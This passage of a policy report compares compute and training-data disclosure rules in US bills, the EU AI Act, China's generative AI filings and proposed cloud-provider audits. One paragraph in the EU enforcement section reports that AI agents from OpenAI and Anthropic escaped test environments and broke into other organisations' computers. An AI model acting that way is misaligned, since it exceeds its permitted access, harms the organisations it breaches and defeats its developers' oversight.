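That draft was the starting point for the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with other members in July 2026. It would require large developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and undergo independent audits. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the original version would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan has since revised the bill.

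By early December there were two major alternatives, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who examines a model and what happens next:

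| Proposal | Who examines the models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |

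Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to register compute or datasets in any of the three. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, but it doesn't mention such a duty either.

One power in the SAFE draft would probably require some form of compute accounting. The regulator could make a company set and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute and data are obvious inputs, and the regulator could not enforce a limit on either without a way to measure it. Evaluators working inside the company could also inspect a training log more easily than an office that receives forms. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it has just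 one Republican sponsor.

Two narrower bills deal with training data directly. An earlier proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the Energy Department their code, weights and training data on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a developer could not release a model without complying and would face daily fines for violations. Officials could then examine the data itself instead of a description of it, but they would also hold some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Congress would have to approve any change to the compute threshold, which could make it slow to update.

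The other bill, which Schiff and Senator John Curtis proposed in February 2026, would create a public register. According to mxdwn's *New Bipartisan Bill Introduced Would Require Companies To File Copyrighted Works* (2026), a company would have to tell the Copyright Office, before releasing a model, which copyrighted works it had trained the model on. The duty would also apply to models already on the market, and companies that failed to disclose would face civil penalties. The bill would not require companies to buy licences for the works. Unions of actors, writers and musicians support it. An author could search the register for their novel, but its absence would not show whether the developer had left it off the list or never used it.

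## The European Union: notified training compute and published data summaries

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone training a very large model to report its training compute to the European Commission, and the developer of almost any general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

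The duties apply to any model on the European market, wherever its developer is based and wherever it was trained, so a developer can't escape them by changing cloud providers. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can avoid the duties by clearly ruling out any use of its model in Europe. If another company then builds the model into a product for the European market, that company takes on the duties instead.

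The Act's definition leaves out models used only for research or development before they reach the market, so a developer might never have to declare a model it keeps for its own use.

### The two compute thresholds

The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That much compute is typical for training a model with about a billion parameters on a lot of data. The Commission raised this threshold after a public consultation, because some of its earlier examples were research models from universities and non-profit groups.

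The figure is only a first test. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is above it but isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A model below it can count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The second threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which 20,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would reach in about 15 days. The law presumes that a model above this level poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm. Its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53 and the cancelled US order, so a developer may have to report to the Commission on a model that no American rule covers.

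The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new act of parliament, and its web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act appear to have left it unchanged, since the summary of them in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* mentions only later dates for high-risk systems and a ban on AI that makes certain sexual content.

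### Notifying the Commission

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or within two weeks of learning that it will. The second deadline is usually the earlier one. Companies reserve chips for a large run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the notification is due before the model has been trained.

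If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep counting training compute. The Commission treats any later training of the model by the same developer as part of the same model, even after release. A model that starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the threshold a year later through repeated updates.

The notification can be very short. Under the guidelines, it should include the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the developer worked it out, including any approximations. It need not include the name of the cloud provider, the number of chips or the dates of the run, so an official who doubted the figure would first have to find out whose records to compare it with.

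Developers can argue that their model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but they have to supply evidence, such as benchmark scores. The Commission strongly advises them to include the number of parameters, the number of training examples and how they prepared the data. An official could use these details to recalculate the compute. A developer that contests its classification gives the Commission much more to check than one that accepts it.

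This argument should become easier to make over time for models just above 10^25 FLOP. The law defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. Grok 4 was trained with about fifty times the threshold amount of compute. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides, and the Commission can reverse a favourable decision if the decision was based on misleading information.

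If a developer doesn't notify, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the developer. It can also classify a model below the threshold if the model is as capable as those above it. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to models it should look at. But someone has to notice that a notification is missing, and outsiders have little information for estimating a model's training compute if its developer publishes neither the parameter count nor the token count.

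### What counts towards the total

As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's abilities. The guidelines give examples on both sides:

| Counts towards the 10^25 threshold | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples thrown away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
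| Training earlier models whose weights went into this one | Training a "teacher" model whose outputs this one learned from |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed the full set to find the best ones.

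The most important omission is the compute used to train the teacher model. Casper and colleagues would include it, while the Frontier Model Forum recommended the narrower count that the Commission has largely adopted. Suppose a developer owns the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 2.04 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer uses it to generate a trillion tokens and trains a new 20-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the tokens takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP and training on them about 1.2 × 10^23. The developer would count 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the new model, about a fortieth of the teacher's training compute. The new model would be far below the systemic-risk threshold, and if the teacher were never placed on the European market, the developer might not have to declare the teacher either.

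The guidelines leave out a teacher model's training compute partly because a developer often doesn't know how much compute went into another company's model. But they also leave it out when the developer trained the teacher itself and does know the amount.

Reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold, and could put Beam over it. Beam's main training stage took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The reinforcement learning stage then used about 294,000 chip-days. If those chips had the same peak speed as those in the main stage, they could have done at most 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Beam would cross the threshold if this stage achieved more than about 12 per cent of that peak. Its engineers measured 18 per cent in the main stage and 7.7 per cent in the least efficient later stage, so an outsider can't tell from the chip-days alone whether Beam crossed the threshold.

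### Estimates and the 30 per cent margin

Developers can estimate compute from the model or from the hardware, using essentially the formulas given earlier, or choose another method. The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. Developers must write down their assumptions. They must count every operation equally, whatever number format the chips used, so they can't lower the total by giving less weight to operations on low-precision numbers.

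The margin makes sense for an estimate made before training, but it blurs the threshold. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could use up to 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. It would not have notified the Commission at the start, and unless it kept careful logs during training, it would not learn that it should have.

An error in assumed utilisation can by itself exceed the permitted margin. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer uses 370,000 H100-hours to train a model. The Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30 per cent, which is also common, the result would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 40 per cent less. A developer that assumes a utilisation rate when it could have measured it may therefore break the rule without realising it.

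Because the guidelines let the developer choose one method, the Commission may not get a second total to compare with the first.

### Models modified by another company

Companies often train existing models further. The Commission treats such a company as the developer of a new model only if the further training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 10^24 FLOP.

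If the first developer kept the original figure secret and the company can't estimate it, the company uses a third of the relevant threshold: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it isn't. For a model as large as Grok 4, a third of the real total would be about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the fallback figure. Customers can therefore have duties that they wouldn't have if the first developer had disclosed the figure.

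A company that exceeds the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and summarise only its own data. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified one is too, and the company must notify the Commission. The Commission expects this to affect few companies for now. The rule seems to have a gap, because several companies could modify a model in turn, each staying just below the threshold, and together add more compute than the original developer used without any of them having to declare it.

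### The public summary of training data

The Commission receives the compute figures, while the data summary is public. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and to help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The duty to publish one covers all general-purpose models, not just those above 10^25 FLOP. Developers of free and open-source models below that level don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators, but they still have to publish the summary.

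Developers must use a form that the Commission published on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) describes the form's three sections, which cover general information about the model, the sources of the data and how the developer processed it. In the processing section, developers explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs from AI training and how they removed illegal content.

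The level of detail depends on where the data came from. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets these requirements for the main sources:

| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of the large ones and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from copyright holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of content |
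| Websites it copied | The names of its crawlers, the collection period, and the top 10 per cent of web domains by amount of content |
| Its own users | Whether it used their data, with a general description |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any, and which models on the market produced it |

A crawler is a program that visits websites and copies their pages. Small companies can list fewer domains, the top 5 per cent or the top 1,000, whichever is less. The synthetic data entry should include the name of any teacher model that is on the market, which partly makes up for the gap in the compute count.

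The form asks for the amount of text only in three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens would fall in the highest band. From that band and Beam's active parameter count, an official could calculate only that training took at least 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

These broad categories protect trade secrets. A developer doesn't have to name the publishers it has paid, so a competitor can't copy its list of suppliers. It also doesn't have to list individual books, articles or pictures, so a novelist could see that a developer copied a certain website but not whether their novel was in the training data. The American bill from Senators Schiff and Curtis would require a list of copyrighted works.

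A developer must publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model by the time the model goes on the European market, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*. If the developer continues training the model, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries. They can leave out information that they no longer have or could recover only with disproportionate effort, as long as they say so and explain why.

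California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires a similar public summary. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists 12 items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. The law covers generative AI systems offered to the public since January 2022, with no compute threshold. It doesn't define how much detail its "high-level summary" needs, and California has no official form like the Commission's. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law forces companies to give up trade secrets and violates their right to free speech.

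### What developers have published

For most of the first year, the largest developers published nothing on the form. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reports on five summaries, most of them from open-source projects. Four passed, including one for Apertus, a Swiss model that earned top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries to assess. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, which explains the missing summaries better than the work involved, since small research teams with far fewer staff had managed to fill in the form.

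More summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. It believed another 20 models should have had one. It found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others had recently released models.

The lab graded 38 of the summaries, mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, as it reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). These are the researchers' grades and not legal findings, but some of the gaps are easy to confirm against the form:

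- No developer listed the websites it had copied, although the form asks for the main domains.
- Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which version. The archive changes with each release, so readers can't look up which pages were in the training data.
- Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers. Website owners need the names to block them.
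- Google published one summary for a whole family of models, although the models differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones.

Many summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. It covered the Luna version of GPT 5.6 but not the Sol version. The lab, AIAL, accepts that this may be legal if Sol is a further-trained version of Luna, since the Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of one model. That rule limits the number of entries, but it also lets a developer decide how much of its range to cover in one document.

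Developers can also sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and sets out ways to comply with the Act. The Commission then focuses on whether they follow the Code. Signing doesn't seem to make companies much more open with the public. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, evaluated 39 models for use in German public offices, partly by checking what their developers disclosed. Signatories scored 27.6 for transparency overall and other developers 26.3. Signatories scored lower than the others on training data (45.1 per cent against 51.2) and on compute and energy use (5.6 per cent against 16.7).

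Signatories could score low on compute without breaking the law, because the Act requires them to give compute figures to the Commission, not to the public. Dalerci and colleagues also published their results in June 2026, before many of the data summaries appeared. The non-signatories may include more open-source developers, who tend to publish technical details anyway. Still, a buyer or copyright holder can't take a signature on the Code as a sign that a company will disclose more.

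### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can now demand information, test models, order changes to them and have them withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, the maximum fine is in the billions of euros.

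The Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". The Commission says it may use its formal powers when talks are not enough. It had been holding these talks with developers for a year before August 2026.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) and *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. An article on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them.

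Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models and asked how they prevent theft of the models, work with outside testers and monitor models after release. Other requests concerned copyright and training data. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the copyright and data requests went to developers that hadn't published a data summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. There were more than 30 such developers. This number is hard to compare with the 20 missing summaries that the Dublin researchers counted, because the Commission has not named the companies and the researchers counted by model rather than by company.

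If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and fine the company if it doesn't answer that one. It can also fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. This gives the Commission a simple way to deal with missing summaries, because anyone can see whether a developer has published one. It is much harder to prove that a published summary leaves something out.

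By 9 November the large developers had replied to the safety questions and the Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the Commission had sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe.

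Developers already had to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said both companies had done so. But she said the Commission didn't have a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A compute register that relied on developers' reports would have a similar weakness, made worse because a large training run is much less likely than a break-in to make the news.

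The replies about training data don't appear to be public, and as of early December the Commission doesn't appear to have fined any developer under these rules.

### What the AI Office can check a declaration against

The Office relies mostly on the developer's own documents to check training compute. It can ask for a model's technical documentation, which must include the number of parameters and the compute used in training. An official can check whether these figures agree with each other and with the notification. This would catch careless mistakes, such as counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, but not figures that the developer had adjusted to match.

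The cloud provider's billing records would be better evidence, but the Act's power to demand information about these models applies to their developers. The Office could ask a developer for its cloud bills and might notice if one were missing or altered. But the guidelines don't describe a separate report from the cloud provider, so the Office would have nothing to compare the bills with unless the provider chose to help.

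In November 2026, three European think tanks and campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued in a letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves. They said the EU should build the capacity to verify those statements, including statements about compute use (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). That would take more specialists. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

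The Office has set up a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations, as well as one for businesses that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer who worked on a training run would know whether the declared compute total was far too low. Reports from such insiders may be the Office's best chance of finding an undeclared run, but they depend on someone willing to risk their career.

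More people can read the data summaries, including the owners of websites and copyrighted works. If a developer names its crawler, a newspaper can search for that name in its own server logs, which the developer doesn't control, and see which pages the crawler downloaded and when. If the newspaper's domain is missing from the summary even though the crawler copied most of its archive, the newspaper has grounds for a complaint. Lawsuits can produce similar evidence. The Dublin researchers note that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly copying users' comments to train Claude, but they found no information about copied websites in Anthropic's summaries.

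WilmerHale reports that the Commission will not audit the content of the training data, although it can act on a complaint or an alert from the scientific panel. Even a full copy of the dataset would not show that the developer had trained on that data and nothing else. Showing that takes technical proof, which the Act doesn't require.

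## China: filing a model and sampling its training data before launch

In China, a company must file a generative AI service with the government before offering it to the public. The filing includes an assessment of the training data, whereas the European Union asks only for a published summary. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). The assessment measures how much unlawful or harmful content the training data contains, so it is a poor way to find out whether the data includes a particular dataset.

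### Who files, and with which office

The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. An earlier draft required every provider to apply for a security assessment (Library of Congress, 2023), but the final version requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), seems to read this phrase broadly. When it announced an enforcement campaign in April 2026, it stressed that all generative AI services had to complete the procedure, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*.

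There are two procedures. Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes which office handles each, and Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a law firm's guide, describes what companies submit:

| | Filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A company offering its own model, or an open-source model that nobody has filed | A company whose app calls a model that is already on file |
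| Office | The provincial cyberspace office, which passes the application to the CAC | The local cyberspace office |
| What the company describes | The model's origin, training data, abilities and safety measures | The operator, the model it calls, the service and its safety measures |
| Total by 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings at the end of 2025. The number has since grown by two-thirds. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out that it is not a count of models or companies.

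The filing requirement has no compute threshold, so a small public chatbot may need a filing, while a company that uses a huge model only internally does not. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), lawyers disagree on whether a standard product sold to any business that wants it counts as a public service. A company that substantially retrains a filed model may have to file the result as its own. The threshold for this in Europe is a third of the original training compute. China has no published figure, so lawyers consider whether the weights and abilities have changed and who controls the new model.

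A company may not launch the service until it has completed the right procedure. It can't avoid filing by calling an unfiled model through another company's interface, because registration is open only to apps built on filed models. A launched app must display the name and filing number of its model, according to the CAC notice in TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

### The data tests

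In February 2024 a national standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document on how providers should carry out the assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The provider records whether it meets each requirement, attaches evidence, and submits the report with its filing. A provider that falls short can still submit the report, with an explanation and a plan for meeting the requirement. The document doesn't specify which failures lead to a refusal.

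A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped to draft it. The full text in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) keeps all the main figures but changes the status of two of them:

| Test | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject any source with more than 5% unlawful or harmful content | Required | Required |
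| Keep records of where the data came from | Required | Required |
| Check at least 4,000 random items by hand, with at least 96% passing | Required, for the training data as a whole | Reference method, for each type of data |
| Check at least 10% of the data with software, with at least 98% passing | Required | Reference method, for each type of data |

The types of data are text, images, audio and video. The two sampling tests now appear in an appendix marked "for reference", so a provider can presumably use another method. The main text still requires the provider to filter all its data.

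An item passes a sampling test if it contains none of the 31 listed risks. These include incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, pornography, ethnic discrimination, copyright infringement and violations of privacy.

The 5 per cent rule applies to each source separately, both before and after collection, so a provider can't hide a very harmful dataset by mixing it with a lot of clean text. A source can be a website domain, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. The 2024 document also banned any information that China's internet rules block, however little of it was harmful, but the 2025 standard omits this ban.

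The required records depend on how the provider obtained the data. The provider needs a licence for open-source data, a contract and proof of origin for data it bought, a collection log for data it gathered itself, and users' permission for anything they typed. Together these records would make a fairly good catalogue of datasets, but the provider keeps them, and the public list of filed services doesn't include them.

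### What 4,000 items can show

The manual test allows 4 per cent of the sample to fail, or 160 items out of 4,000. Suppose a regulator wants to exclude a dataset that makes up 0.1 per cent of the training data. The expected number of its items in the sample is:

4,000 × 0.001 = 4

Even if all four failed, the provider could have another 156 failures and still pass. The four items might well pass, because the checkers are looking for harmful content and not for the dataset the items came from. A collection of published virology papers could help someone make a dangerous virus without containing anything on the list of 31 risks. A share of 0.1 per cent can also be a lot of text, about 24 billion tokens for Beam's main training stage.

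The software test has the same limitation despite its much larger sample. It allows 2 per cent of items to fail, which is 20 times the dataset's share.

Comparing every item in the sample with a copy of the dataset could be more useful. There is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of the 4,000 items comes from the dataset, so a checker would probably find a match. If the dataset made up only 0.01 per cent of the training data, the chance would fall to 33 per cent, so finding no match would not prove that the dataset was absent. Neither document defines an "item". A whole book and a one-line comment might each count as one, so a dataset's share of the items could be very different from its share of the text.

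The sample measures average content well. If 5 per cent of the items were harmful, a random sample would contain about 200 failures on average and would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. But a provider closer to the limit could draw another sample after failing. If 4.5 per cent of the items were harmful, about one random sample in 15 would pass, and neither document requires the provider to report the ones that failed.

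The 2025 appendix contains a stricter test that could expose an undeclared dataset. The assessor picks at least 1,000 random items from the data the provider collected itself and checks that each has a record of its collection, such as its source and a timestamp. The provider fails if any item lacks one. If 0.1 per cent of this data had no record, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one such item about 63 per cent of the time. The test works only if the sample comes from the data the provider trained on and the records are genuine.

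### Who checks the provider's work

The provider draws the samples itself or hires another company to do it. Under the 2024 document, a provider that does its own assessment needs signatures from its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters. Regulators can use both documents as a reference, but neither requires an official to repeat the sampling.

An official can repeat the tests of the model's answers more easily than the test of its training data. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers to 1,000 or more test questions must be free of the listed risks, and an official can check this by using the service. To repeat the data test, the official would need access to the training data.

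Police have since inspected some of the filed and registered services, and the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published the results on 6 December 2026. More than 60 per cent of the inspected companies had problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data. According to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), the bureau named untraceable data sources as one of the most common weaknesses. It also found that a leading developer had left the training and vetting of its data labellers entirely to suppliers, although the 2024 document required providers to examine labellers themselves.

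These results suggest that many filings describe procedures that companies don't follow. The published accounts don't give the number of companies inspected or explain how the police chose them, so the 60 per cent figure may not apply to all filed services. The figure also includes labelling problems, which have little to do with whether data was sampled honestly. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reports that the bureau described filing as an entry procedure, not proof of safety.

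### Refusals and penalties

The CAC regularly publishes the number of completed filings but not the number of refused or withdrawn applications, so outsiders can't calculate how many applicants fail.

More is known about enforcement against services already running. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reports that the campaign, which began in April 2026, removed more than 14,000 AI products and nine illegal open-source datasets in its first phase. The campaign's targets included missing filings, weak content filters and unlabelled AI-generated material, but the product total isn't broken down by violation.

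Local penalties have mostly concerned harmful content and missing filings, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. In one example from the law firm's guide, a company built an app on a filed model and assumed the model's filing covered the app. Officials disagreed and ordered the company to correct the problem. No case of a penalty for a false data sample appears to have been published.

### Compute is recorded elsewhere, if at all

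The two technical documents don't require providers to report a model's training compute, the number of chips or the name of the cloud provider. The closest requirement, in the 2024 document, was that providers assess the security of their supply of chips, software and computing power. The aim was to find out whether the supply would remain stable if, for example, a foreign seller stopped deliveries. The application form might require more, but the published descriptions of the filing don't mention compute.

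Other parts of the government collect figures on data centres. The industry ministry reported that China had 2,592 exaFLOP per second of AI computing capacity at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year (ITHome's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座，千兆光网 10G PON 端口达 3340 万个* (2026)). This would equal the peak speed of about 2.6 million H100s if both were measured in the same number format. The figure is a national total of capacity and does not include who used the machines or for which model.

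Shanghai has more detailed systems, but they are tied to benefits that companies choose to apply for. Computing suppliers that want a place on the city's list of recommended providers must connect their data centres to its energy-monitoring platform (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2025 年度“模塑申城”工程服务商推荐目录申报工作的通知*, 2025). The city also subsidises AI developers that rent computing power. They can apply directly or through their supplier, which uses a municipal platform for allocating computing power (the commission's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织 2026 年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, 2026).

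These claims could show officials which developer rented from which supplier. But the subsidy excludes machines rented from an affiliated company, so a large technology group that supplies its own AI lab would not appear in them. Even when a developer does claim, the filing does not state how much compute it used for training, so officials would have no total to compare with the rental.

### Filing as a condition of entering the market

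China's system shows that a government can make registration a condition of selling an AI service, wherever the developer trained the model and whichever cloud provider it used. Apple completed the required filing for Apple Intelligence on 8 July 2026, and by the end of September the government's approval records for several iPhone models included filing numbers for Apple Intelligence and two Alibaba models, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026). Other foreign companies also file through a Chinese subsidiary. Siemens filed its own model, while Mercedes-Benz built its car assistant on a ByteDance model.

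App stores and network operators make the rule harder to avoid. Huawei now checks whether generative AI services in its app store have registered. Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, the CAC can also have technical measures taken against foreign services that break the rules. A government that doesn't block foreign websites would find such a rule harder to enforce, because its citizens could use an unregistered service hosted abroad.

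A more basic objection to copying the system is the purpose of its checks. Convergence Analysis, a research group, concluded in 2024 that China's register was mainly a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. Several of the 31 risks, such as harming the national image, would be unacceptable grounds for rejecting training data in countries that protect political speech.

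Another government could keep the requirement to file before launch but ask for a list of datasets and a compute total instead. Its officials would find these filings harder to check than China's. Officials can look for banned content by asking a chatbot questions, but they can't learn from its answers how much compute was used to train it, and they could rarely reconstruct the list of datasets.

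## Accounting by cloud providers: counting each customer's compute

Officials in China appear to have no compute total to check when they review a filing, and the European Commission gets its totals from developers. A cloud provider could supply an independent figure, because it bills customers by the chip-hour (one chip rented for one hour). Since 2023, researchers have proposed that providers check who their largest customers are, record how much compute these customers use, and report to the government.

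### From identity checks to compute audits

The idea grew out of a gap in US export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China but still let Chinese companies rent the same chips over the internet. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) pointed out this gap but opposed a complete ban on such rentals, which could take business from American cloud companies and push China to build its own supply. It also argued that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones. A provider can cut off a customer at any time and already knows how much compute the customer uses, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

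One proposal is a know-your-customer (KYC) check like the one banks carry out. Providers would verify the identity of anyone renting more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report customers who matched a government-supplied risk profile. The government could then order providers to refuse them service. The threshold would be set in total operations, which providers can work out from the chip-hours they bill. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

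A year later, Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers. Under Executive Order 14110, since cancelled, cloud companies were to report only on foreign customers, and Heim and colleagues wanted similar checks on American customers too. A developer would declare what it was using the machines for, such as training several small models instead of one large one, and the provider would compare the declaration with its own measurements. The provider could also control access by withholding a large cluster until the developer proved that it had notified the government of the planned run.

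Avellar and Grunewald described this accounting in 2026 and called it a "compute provisioning audit". The United States could sell chips to foreign cloud companies on condition that they limit how much compute they supply to customers outside the United States, and the audit would check whether they complied. Avellar and Grunewald classed the audit as novel, meaning that nobody was yet using it to check export controls.

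### The four steps of an audit

The cloud provider carries out every step:

1. It collects its allocation logs, which record who had which machines and when, together with its bills. It adds readings of utilisation or power draw if it has them.
2. It calculates the compute each customer used with the hardware formula (chips × peak speed × utilisation × time).
3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs and compares them with the chip-hours it billed.
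4. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to an accredited auditor.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. The provider bills 7.2 million chip-hours, but the jobs in its logs add up to only 6.5 million. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 does about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, which gives these totals:

| Record | Chip-hours | Compute at 40% utilisation |
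|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the logs | 6.5 million | 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Billed, but not in the logs | 0.7 million | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total billed | 7.2 million | 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP |

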